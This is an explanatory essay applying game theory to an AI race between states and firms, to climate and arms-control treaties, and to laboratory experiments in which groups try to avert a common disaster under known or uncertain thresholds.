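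They also argued that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that more people are worried. But *C* measures how bad the disaster is relative to the value of the prize, and governments may also have come to value the prize more highly.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The case for racing towards superintelligence usually relies on its military value: whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else, so a country has to race even if it would prefer that nobody did. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accepted that premise and argued that it makes racing self-defeating. They also accepted that states are well informed and care above all about survival. From these assumptions they derived three dangers:

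- **War:** a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.
- **Loss of control:** an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, and a race would leave less time to make it controllable.
- **Concentrated power:** the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

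A state that takes these dangers seriously would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, so Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust game. In their illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back against a racing rival 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same, compared with 50 per cent in the halibut captains' trust game. The low threshold supports their claim that checks on a rival could be good enough even if they are far from perfect, but it depends on mutual restraint being worth five times as much as racing alone.

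War and concentrated power also differ from the disaster in Tan's model because they don't harm both sides equally. A rival's attack would hit the country that was racing, and a coup would threaten its own government. These harms don't cancel out, even when the other state is racing too. Katzke and Futerman nevertheless assumed that racing is the better reply to a racing rival. Their example is an American government that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead.

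Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reached a similar conclusion through a series of payoff tables. They began with the view they opposed, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the rival races 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They lowered the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, but racing was still each side's best choice. They then lowered the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a leader might not gain lasting dominance. Rivals could steal its model, sabotage its data centres, or stay close enough behind that no single advance would be decisive.

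Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this table gives only weak support for restraint. Racing and holding back are each worth 3 against a restrained rival, and racing is better against one that races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Restraint is the better choice only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing while the rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that it might be, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own and the risks could be far worse than losing to a rival.

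Tan considers what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took no position on that case. They replied that no rival is certain to race, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to do so. In mid-2025 they thought no full race to AGI was under way yet. If they were right, a country could start one by acting as though it had already begun.

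Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the models above, that is true if the danger outweighs the gain from racing alone and each government has enough reason to expect restraint from the other. If the danger is smaller than that gain, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. No one has measured either quantity, so calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game is a judgement about the size of the danger and the gain, which game theory cannot establish.

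### A threshold that moves

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose more than once and the danger changes, whereas in most of these models each side chooses once and the danger is fixed. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond a safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety research can handle. There is no risk below the threshold, but above it the risk can grow with distance. The threshold advances at a fraction *g* of full racing speed, while models of treaties among many countries often use a fixed one. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

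Racing at full speed increases a firm's own profits at a rate α and reduces its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. If both keep pace with the threshold, each firm's profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no risk. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when the risk from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth that pacing gives up. Because the risk may rise as a race goes on, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the changing risk does.

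A firm may also want to slow down when its rival will not. Suppose it is slightly ahead, at the safety threshold. By pacing, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α in its own profits, but it keeps both firms safe until the rival catches up. This is worth doing if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. These two cutoffs create three regions:

| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
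| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Firms race, and permanent joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is possible, and racing in all circumstances is not |

In an invented example, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent, and safety research moves at half of full racing speed. The cutoffs are then annual disaster risks of 5 and 10 per cent. At 3 per cent, both firms race. At 7 per cent, each will pace if it expects the other to respond in kind, but will race against a rival that always races. At 12 per cent, a leader would slow down even if its rival kept racing.

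This limits the role of Tan's result. Only the more advanced firm's progress creates risk, so a follower makes nobody safer by slowing down. The risk of disaster therefore affects the leader's decision but not the follower's. If its rival always races, a leader in the middle region still prefers to race, but the difference can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up, then raced again, earned about 1.5 per cent less than one that never slowed.

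The threat of a future race can sustain pacing in the middle region. Below the lower cutoff, the danger is too small for this threat to work, and a firm can always do better by racing than by pacing permanently. If firms there also discount future profits heavily enough, no combination of threats and promises prevents a race.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety research moved at 80 per cent of racing speed in the invented example, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. But in Gan's model, companies responded to more productive safety research by racing faster. The effect could go either way in practice, depending on whether companies limit their speed to match safety research or treat its progress as a reason to go faster.

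Pacing also has to start early enough. Systems beyond the threshold still create risk during a pause, so firms far past it would lose growth during a long wait while the danger continued. These firms race on, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. Firms in this model count only their own lost profits as the cost of disaster. If they also cared about harm to other people, they would pace at lower levels of risk.

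### Hidden capabilities

Secrecy weakens pacing by an amount that depends on how long the secrecy lasts and how large the danger is. Fudenberg and Koh calculated that if firms see each other's systems only after a fixed delay *L*, a firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lasting lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

Pacing fails at any delay if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if it is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, firms gain by cheating once the delay exceeds a certain limit. In the invented example, with future profits discounted at 15 per cent a year and a constant hazard, that limit is about two years if the annual risk is 6 per cent and about eight years if it is 8 per cent. If profits and risks changed five times as fast, the limits would be one-fifth as long. A firm that wants its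 rival to pace may therefore benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on its unreleased systems, because this makes its own promise to pace easier to believe.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

Almost all of these results assume that both sides see the same danger. Suppose, in the worked example, that one side believes *C* is 3 and the other believes it is 1. The less worried side will race whatever its rival does. If a second racer adds no risk, the worried side will race too, because holding back would not reduce the risk. If each racer adds its own risk, the worried side will hold back and probably lose the prize to its less worried rival. Convincing only one side of the danger does not stop the race in either case.

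The two sides may also agree about how bad a disaster would be but disagree about who is more likely to cause it. In Tan's model, a state that believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. With *D* at 100 and a difference of five percentage points, that incentive is 5, enough to justify a deployment costing 1 even if the prize were worth nothing. If each state thinks its own AGI is safer, a greater fear of disaster makes both hurry. A state that trusts its rival's precautions more than its own would instead become more willing to give way as *D* rose.

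Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, and could speed it up if each side blamed the other's carelessness. In the worked example, an accident that convinced both sides that *C* was 10 instead of 3 would lower the confidence each needed in the other from 65 to 22 per cent. That could be enough to stop the race, unless each was already convinced that the other would carry on.

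Two equally frightened rivals can still race if each underestimates the other's fear. If both believe *C* is 10 but each thinks the other believes it is 1, each will expect the other to race and will race as well. They could stop if each learned what the other believed. Public warnings may help, but a government that intends to race also has reason to sound frightened, since its rival may then slow down.

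## Theory of treaties: free riding, trade penalties and verification

Most of the models so far involve a few rivals. When a shared danger involves nearly every country, as many do, free riding is the main obstacle to cooperation. No world government can make countries contribute their share, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member gains by joining and complying with it.

### A treaty with three members

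In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many members such a treaty can hold. In an invented example of his method, each of 100 identical countries can take an action, such as cutting pollution, that costs it 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone loses 1.5, so none does, although each would gain 97.5 if they all acted.

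Now suppose countries can sign a treaty whose members decide together whether to act. With two members, each would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so they do not act. With three, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so they act. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop acting, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to zero. If a fourth country joins, it gets 1.5 instead of the 3 it got outside. Three is therefore the only stable size. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit.

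| | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No treaty** | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Three members** | 0.5 | 3 | 292.5 |
| **All 100 countries** | 97.5 | – | 9,750 |

The stable treaty achieves 3 per cent of the possible gain, and countries that don't join it do six times as well as its members.

An agreement that everyone will stop cooperating if any country leaves would not hold the full treaty of 100 countries together. Once one had left, the other 99 would each get 96.5 by continuing to cooperate and nothing by stopping, so they would continue, and the leaver would get 99. Barrett showed that repeating the game indefinitely doesn't solve this, because countries will not carry out a punishment that hurts them too much. With these numbers, at most three countries can sustain full cooperation, even when they can punish defectors later. Two countries always can if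 they are patient and each can see what the other does. Free riding is therefore a much smaller obstacle to a deal between two superpowers than to one among a hundred countries.

Raising the cost of action to 99.5 would bring all 100 countries into the treaty, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concluded that countries cooperate least when they have the most to gain from cooperating.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), a survey of climate treaty models, confirmed that the standard version gives at most three members, but described others that allow more. In one, countries also invest in clean technology. A country that has already invested can expect tougher demands at the next negotiation, so short agreements discourage investment, which hurts everyone. A small group of members may still choose a short agreement, hoping that others will join later. The prospect of a short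 agreement makes staying out less attractive, so more countries join.

Harstad and Barrett also disagree about whether cheating is harder to prevent than withdrawal. Barrett argued that a treaty able to stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. Harstad thought compliance might be harder to secure than membership, because a country chooses every day whether to comply, and the others keep complying until they notice a breach.

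A treaty can easily gain members by asking for little. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, observed that the United Nations climate convention had nearly universal membership and perfect compliance but did not require any member to cut emissions. An effective climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and demand large cuts.

### Clauses, penalties and payments

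Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only after a certain number of countries sign. Setting the number at 100 in the example would not end free riding. One refusal would cancel the whole treaty under the clause, but the other 99 countries would then want to drop the clause and go ahead, for the same reason that they would not punish a leaver. The clause is more useful when countries want to join as long as enough others do.

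Trade restrictions can put countries in that position. Suppose free trade between any two of the 100 countries is worth 0.05 to each, and that treaty members and outsiders impose tariffs on each other that wipe out this gain. If 65 other countries have joined, a country that joins trades freely with those 65, which is worth 3.25. If it stays out, it trades freely with the other 34 outsiders, which is worth 1.70. The difference of 1.55 is slightly more than the 1.5 it saves by free riding, so it joins. With only 64 other members, the difference is 1.45, and it stays out.

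The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust game with 100 players, in which everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria. A clause that brings the treaty into force at 66 signatures now makes signing safe, because a signature doesn't bind a country until then, and each member has at least 65 partners once the treaty takes effect.

This calculation follows a model in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019). They showed that if outsiders can retaliate with tariffs of their own, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will therefore stay out. If free trade with everybody is worth less than free riding, tariffs don't help, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

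Barrett and Dannenberg then had groups of five students play the game for money. A player gained 3 by free riding, and free trade with the other four was worth 12 in some groups and 4 in others. In one version, any one player could link trade to the common good. Where trade was worth 12, 15 of the 19 groups that tried linking coordinated very successfully. Where it was worth 4, all 20 groups tried linking and fewer than half succeeded. In another version, also with trade worth 4, linking required four of the five votes and bound those who voted for it. Three quarters of the groups tried it, and all of those succeeded.

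Trade penalties also have to be credible. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start. Barrett used the episode to show how a credible threat can work without being carried out, but warned that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy.

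Members can also pay others to join. In the original example, the three members could each give a fourth country 0.5. The fourth would do as well as it did outside the treaty, and the payoff to each of the three would rise from 0.5 to 1. But any of the three could then get 3 by leaving, so the scheme works only if they are committed to staying. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a refunding scheme meant to encourage countries to join, stay and cut emissions.

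Payments are easier to sustain when some countries would act anyway. Barrett argued that every industrial country would have gained by banning ozone-destroying chemicals even if no other country did, so the harder task was to make a ban attractive to poorer countries. India at first refused to join the ozone treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts that India signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and members promised payments to help it phase out the chemicals.

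### When the danger has a known threshold

In the examples above, each country's action helps a little, however many others act. Some dangers instead have a threshold, beyond which a disaster happens or becomes likely. Suppose a disaster costs each of the 100 countries *X* unless they all act. If the other 99 are acting, a country that refuses saves 1.5 and loses *X*, so it acts whenever *X* is above 1.5. No tariffs or payments are needed because, as Barrett (2013) put it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces" such an agreement. The treaty only has to assure each country that the rest will act.

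A treaty can leave a deserter worse off than a member. Barrett considered six players with €40 each. Unless they contribute €120 between them, they have a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they have left. The treaty asks each for €20. If one player leaves, the other five cut their combined contribution from €100 to €84 and count on the deserter to contribute the remaining €36. If it does, it keeps €4 and each of the others keeps €23.20. If it contributes nothing, it has a 90 per cent chance of losing its €40, so it keeps €4 on average. Both outcomes are worse than the €20 it would have kept as a member.

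The disaster has to be large enough for a treaty to prevent it. In one of Barrett's examples, with 20 countries and a known threshold, avoiding the disaster is worth the cost to the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, but a treaty can prevent it only if each would lose more than about 420. Between those figures, all the countries would be better off avoiding the disaster, but each would gain by leaving the work to the others.

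Uncertainty about the threshold weakens this incentive, because one country's refusal probably won't matter. In the example of 100 countries, if scientists know only that between 51 and 100 of them must act, with each number equally likely, and the other 99 are acting, one country's refusal causes the disaster only if all 100 are needed. The chance of that is one in 50. The expected loss from refusing is therefore *X*/50, so *X* must be above 75 before the country will act, compared with 1.5 when the threshold was certain.

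Uncertainty about the size of the disaster does not have this effect. If *X* is equally likely to be 0 or 4, its average is 2, which is still above 1.5, so countries that go by averages will act. In Barrett's model, an uncertain threshold can mean that the group should cut emissions more, yet lead individual countries to cut less. Barrett joked that a doomsday machine set to go off at a fixed concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the problem, since the threshold would then be known. Laboratory experiments can test the model's prediction.

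Countries still have some incentive to hold back when the threshold is uncertain. If *X* were 1,000, a one-in-50 chance of causing the disaster would be an expected loss of 20, far more than the 1.5 saved. Someone who believes that a disaster would end civilisation could therefore accept Barrett's reasoning and still expect countries to cooperate, but only if they also believe that each country thinks its own restraint could prevent the disaster. A country that expects others to cross the threshold anyway does not have this reason to hold back.

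### Inspections that reveal too much

Military rivals can monitor each other more closely than a hundred countries can, but they have more to fear from being monitored. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states keep arming, when they could negotiate the same outcome and save the money, because inspection strict enough to detect cheating may also show the inspecting state how to win a war. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

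In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Let secret arming cost 1 and have a 20 per cent chance of success in each period. Success is worth 20 more to the arming state than the collapse of the deal, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3. The deal saves the two sides 5 in arms and conflict, and the monitoring state can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. The other state loses the reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become visible, or if it fails and gets caught. If τ is the chance of detecting a failed attempt, the deal can hold when 5(0.2 + 0.8τ) is at least 3, which requires τ to be at least one half. (These invented numbers leave out the discounting of future payoffs.)

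If spies and satellites can detect cheating half the time, the deal works without inspectors. If they detect it only 30 per cent of the time, the states need inspections as well. But inspectors who visit a base to check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If that knowledge makes attacking worth more to the monitoring state than what it gets from the deal, that state will break the deal. There may be no level of inspection that catches enough cheating to satisfy one side without exposing the other to attack.

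Coe and Vaynman argued that Iraq had no weapons programme to hide after the Gulf War, but obstructed inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which each side could count through ordinary espionage.

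The problem is worse for technologies with both civilian and military uses, which Vaynman and Volpe study in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which one it makes may also learn trade secrets. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military forms are so closely entwined.

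Better monitoring instruments do not necessarily help, because the information that confirms compliance can also give a rival a military advantage (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021). In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) described how this could become a cycle in talks on AI. A government that fears spying releases less data, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. Methods that confirm compliance without revealing anything else would ease the trade-off, if they worked against a determined state.

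Coe and Vaynman's theory assumes that both sides would like a deal if they could verify compliance. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that they may not be open to a deal in the first place. Each side wants the shared gains from an agreement but also the best possible terms, and may hold out for those terms.

### Promises that a stronger rival will not keep

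Even perfect inspection may not be enough when power is shifting. The political scientist James Fearon made this commitment problem a standard explanation of war in the 1990s. Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 a year by going to war. State A would win today with probability 0.7, so fighting is worth 60 a year to A. Next year B will have a new weapon that reverses the odds. B can then get 60 a year by fighting, so A will keep at most 40.

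Both would do better than in a war today if B promised to leave A with 65 permanently and kept that promise. But B would have no reason to keep it once it was stronger, and A knows this. Even if B gave A the whole 100 in the first year, from the fourth year on A's total would be lower than what it could have won by attacking today. So A attacks, although neither side is mistaken about anything.

A shared fear of war can solve this problem. If each side lost 40 a year from war instead of 10, attacking would be worth only 30 to A, and a peaceful bargain next year could leave A with up to 70. Fear of the new weapon itself helps only if it stops B from building the weapon or using the advantage. If the weapon is a dangerous technology, A may see the danger clearly and attack sooner.

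An arms deal with inspections can help when secret arming would shift the balance of power, because a state caught arming loses its reward under the deal. It can't prevent a shift caused by one economy growing faster than another. It also wouldn't appeal to a state that expects to win the race. Daley noted that if a lead in AI could bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring that gave its rival time to respond.

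How serious this is for AI depends on how much AI would change the balance of power. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argued that AGI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, so both sides would remain vulnerable and have less reason to attack first. Karl Mueller replied in effect that beliefs matter more than facts here, because a government that feared its rival was about to gain this ability might attack even if the fear was unfounded.

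### What each theory predicts

Under all these theories, recognising a danger can be enough for rivals to cooperate, but the theories differ on when. They can therefore be checked against the ozone treaty, arms control and the AI race.

| Theory | Recognising the danger should be enough when | Evidence against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Free riding** | Each country gains by acting alone, or only a few countries need to act | Many countries keep a costly treaty that has no penalties or payments |
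| **Trade penalties** | Never by itself; countries join once enough trading partners have | Countries stay out after most of their partners have joined, at a loss greater than the cost of joining |
| **Known threshold** | Countries know where the threshold is, can coordinate, and would each lose more than their share of the cost | Cooperation is just as strong when the threshold is uncertain |
| **Transparency and security** | Rivals can detect cheating from outside, or inspections reveal little else | Rivals accept inspections that expose important military secrets |
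| **Shifting power** | Neither side expects a lasting advantage, or both fear war more than decline | A leader gives up a decisive advantage with no guarantee in return |

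## Laboratory games in which a group must avert a common disaster

Barrett's theory of thresholds predicts that groups will usually avert a disaster if they know exactly how much it takes, and usually fail if they don't. Researchers have tested this with students playing for real money. Most of these experiments use some version of a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, in which six people must together put a target amount into a common account or risk losing the money they have left.

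### From a player's seat

Six anonymous players sit at computers, each with €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then sees what the others gave. The players can't communicate. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, they all keep the rest of their money. If it holds less, they don't get their contributions back and may lose the rest of their money too. A fair share is €2 a round, or €20 in total.

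Milinski and colleagues set the chance of loss at 10 per cent for some groups, 50 per cent for others and 90 per cent for the rest. Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*, reported how often the groups reached €120:

| Chance of loss | Average kept if nobody gives | Kept if everyone gives a fair share | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | €36 | €20 | 0% |
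| **50%** | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| **90%** | €4 | €20 | 50% |

When the risk of disaster was 10 per cent, players did better on average by giving nothing than by giving enough to avert it. At 50 per cent, the two choices were equally good. Giving enough was clearly better only at 90 per cent, and even then half the groups fell short, though they came close. A near miss is the worst result, because the players pay almost the full cost and face the same risk as a group that paid nothing.

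Hurlstone and colleagues concluded that people must perceive a high risk before they will cooperate, but that perceiving it is not enough. The payoffs can explain why high risk is needed without any special effect of fear, since players gave more when giving was more likely to pay.

The failures at 90 per cent may have happened more because players could not communicate than because they were selfish. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014), players could propose a group total before the first and sixth rounds. All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it, seven of them exactly. The penalty for missing it was slightly different, a certain loss of 90 per cent of the remaining money, so the proposals may not explain all of the improvement.

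### When the threshold is uncertain

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) separated uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be from uncertainty about how much it would take to prevent it, although the two often occur together. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and ran four versions of a game, each with ten groups of ten players.

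Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each player lost €15. The players first proposed a group total and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. They then contributed simultaneously, in a single round.

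In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. In the other versions, after the players had contributed, a computerised spinning wheel set the damage (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both. The average damage and the average threshold were the same in every version.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided disaster |
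|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **Damage** | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Threshold** | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Damage and threshold** | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the damage had no significant effect. Uncertainty about the threshold roughly halved contributions, and all 20 groups that faced it suffered the disaster. Four of them had contributed enough for a 7 to 20 per cent chance of escaping, but each time the wheel stopped at a threshold above their total. Hurlstone and colleagues' 2016 review counted these four as successes, though they had only improved their odds. When the threshold was known, two groups failed, each because a single player gave far less than promised.

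The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, each player finishes with €32.50 if everyone contributes 15 chips. If one player instead contributes nothing, that player saves €6 but causes the disaster and ends up €9.75 worse off.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group does best by contributing all 200 chips. Each player then finishes with €30, compared with €16 if nobody contributes. But within that range, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. That player also receives the €0.05 payment, so a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20. A player therefore gains €8 by not buying the ten expensive chips. If all ten players do this, the group contributes at most 100 chips and the disaster is certain.

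### How much uncertainty breaks cooperation

The same calculation gives a dividing line. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of *R* chips, an extra chip within that range returns 15/*R* + 0.05 euros. That is at least the €1 cost only if *R* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of the line, again with ten groups for each:

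| Threshold | Return on a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exactly 150** | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. Widening the range by just five chips at each end made every group fail. This strongly supports the theory, because Barrett and Dannenberg had calculated where cooperation should break down. But the results in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012, so the two papers appear to share that data and should not count as separate confirmations.

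If the disaster cost each player €150 instead of €15, full cooperation would be an equilibrium even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this, so their experiments support the claim that uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation, but not the claim that it must do so however large the loss.

Even an uncertain threshold led groups to contribute more than no threshold did. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) included groups that played the chip game without any disaster. Each chip still paid €0.05 to everyone, so the group did best by contributing its 100 cheap chips, but each player did best by contributing none. These groups gave 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the disaster had an uncertain threshold and 151 when the threshold was known. Warning of a disaster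 without identifying its threshold may therefore increase effort by more than half and still fail to prevent the disaster. Groups with an uncertain threshold also gave a smaller share of what was best for them, less than two fifths compared with about half for groups without a disaster.

Cooperation held up better when players could respond to each other over several rounds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues also ran their ten-round game with a threshold between €0 and €240:

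- **Known odds:** every multiple of €20 in the range was equally likely. Groups gave €101 on average, compared with €121 when they knew the threshold.
- **Unknown odds:** another participant, who did not know the purpose, had decided how likely each value was. Groups gave €83 on average, and the totals ranged from €26 to €118.

With known odds, the best total for the group was only €100, because players who give more have less left to protect. These groups therefore did nearly as well as they could, although purely self-interested players would have given €40 at most. Repeated play seems to have prevented much of the collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg found in a single round, although the games also differed in group size and payoffs.

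### Why promises fail

In the 2012 experiment, players who knew the threshold used their proposals to agree on a plan. At least 83 per cent proposed exactly 150 chips, and 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, the group's best total was 200, but only about a third of players proposed it. Players told Barrett and Dannenberg in a questionnaire that they thought a lower figure was more believable, and so more likely to persuade others to contribute. Most players in these groups gave less than they had pledged.

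The players could communicate equally well whether the threshold was known or uncertain. When it was known, they were in a trust game, where promises are believable. When it was uncertain, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player can use a promise to get others to pay.

Public criticism did little to close this gap. In a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, players facing an uncertain threshold could express approval or disapproval of each other's pledges or contributions. According to Hurlstone and colleagues' 2016 review, this raised proposals and pledges slightly and contributions even less. However, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped cooperative players keep giving after their group had fallen behind, though it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

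When the odds were unknown in Dannenberg and colleagues' game, a group's first-round contributions were strongly correlated with its later ones (0.78, where 1 is a perfect match), but its first proposals were not reliably correlated with later giving. The link between early and later contributions may be partly because generous people keep giving. But giving money early can also reassure other players in a way that a promise does not. In these groups, 40 per cent of players said they had given less than they planned because others gave little, compared with 3 per cent of those who knew the threshold.

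### Unequal players

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used the six-player game with a 50 per cent risk of loss. A computer made the contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups it took €2 a round from each player. In unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players began the free rounds with €28 and the others with €40. Some groups could also make non-binding pledges, once before the free rounds and once partway through them.

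| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal groups** | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| **Unequal groups** | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

Inequality changed what counted as a fair plan. If everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, the rich players would finish with €26, better than the €20 they could expect by giving nothing. The poor players would finish with €14, exactly what they could expect by giving nothing, so they had a reason to cooperate only if the rich paid more.

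In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid more, and by the end rich and poor had contributed amounts that did not differ significantly. In the groups that failed, the rich had given about €13 each and the poor about €18. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players agreed that the rich should contribute more, compared with 62 per cent of the rich players. With ten groups in each version, even the rise from two successes to six could be partly luck, though the pattern of who paid makes the explanation more convincing.

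A disaster may also threaten some players more than others. Burton-Chellew and colleagues tested this in 2013 with groups of two rich and four poor players. Hurlstone and colleagues reported that 75 per cent of groups succeeded when the rich faced the higher risk, but only 13 per cent did when the poor faced it. When wealth and risk were both equal, 88 per cent succeeded. Both kinds of unequal group had the same total wealth and target. A shared danger can therefore produce little cooperation if the richest players, who can most easily pay, face the least risk.

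### Warnings along the way

In Barrett and Dannenberg's tests, players knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. A real early-warning signal would arrive after a period of greater uncertainty, when cooperation might already have broken down. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested such signals with 240 people at the University of Western Australia (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 2025).

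Players started the ten-round game with $40 each and were certain to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money if their group fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the range.

| What players knew | Average total contributed | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
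|---|---|---|
| **$120 throughout** | $119 | 90% |
| **$0–$240 throughout** | $101 | 42% |
| **$0–$240, then $84–$156** | $109 | 38% |
| **$0–$240, then $108–$132** | $124 | 61% |

The less precise warning did not help. The precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding disaster also rose, from 42 to 61 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant. The experiment had only ten groups of each kind, so it could easily have missed a real effect of this size. These results suggest that a precise warning can revive cooperation, but perhaps not enough to avert the disaster.

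Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe. If a group stops at $120, each player has $20 left but faces a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and so ends up with $11 on average. If each player gave another $2, they would all keep $18 for certain. But the groups gave $124 on average, almost exactly what Hurlstone and colleagues had calculated for self-interested players.

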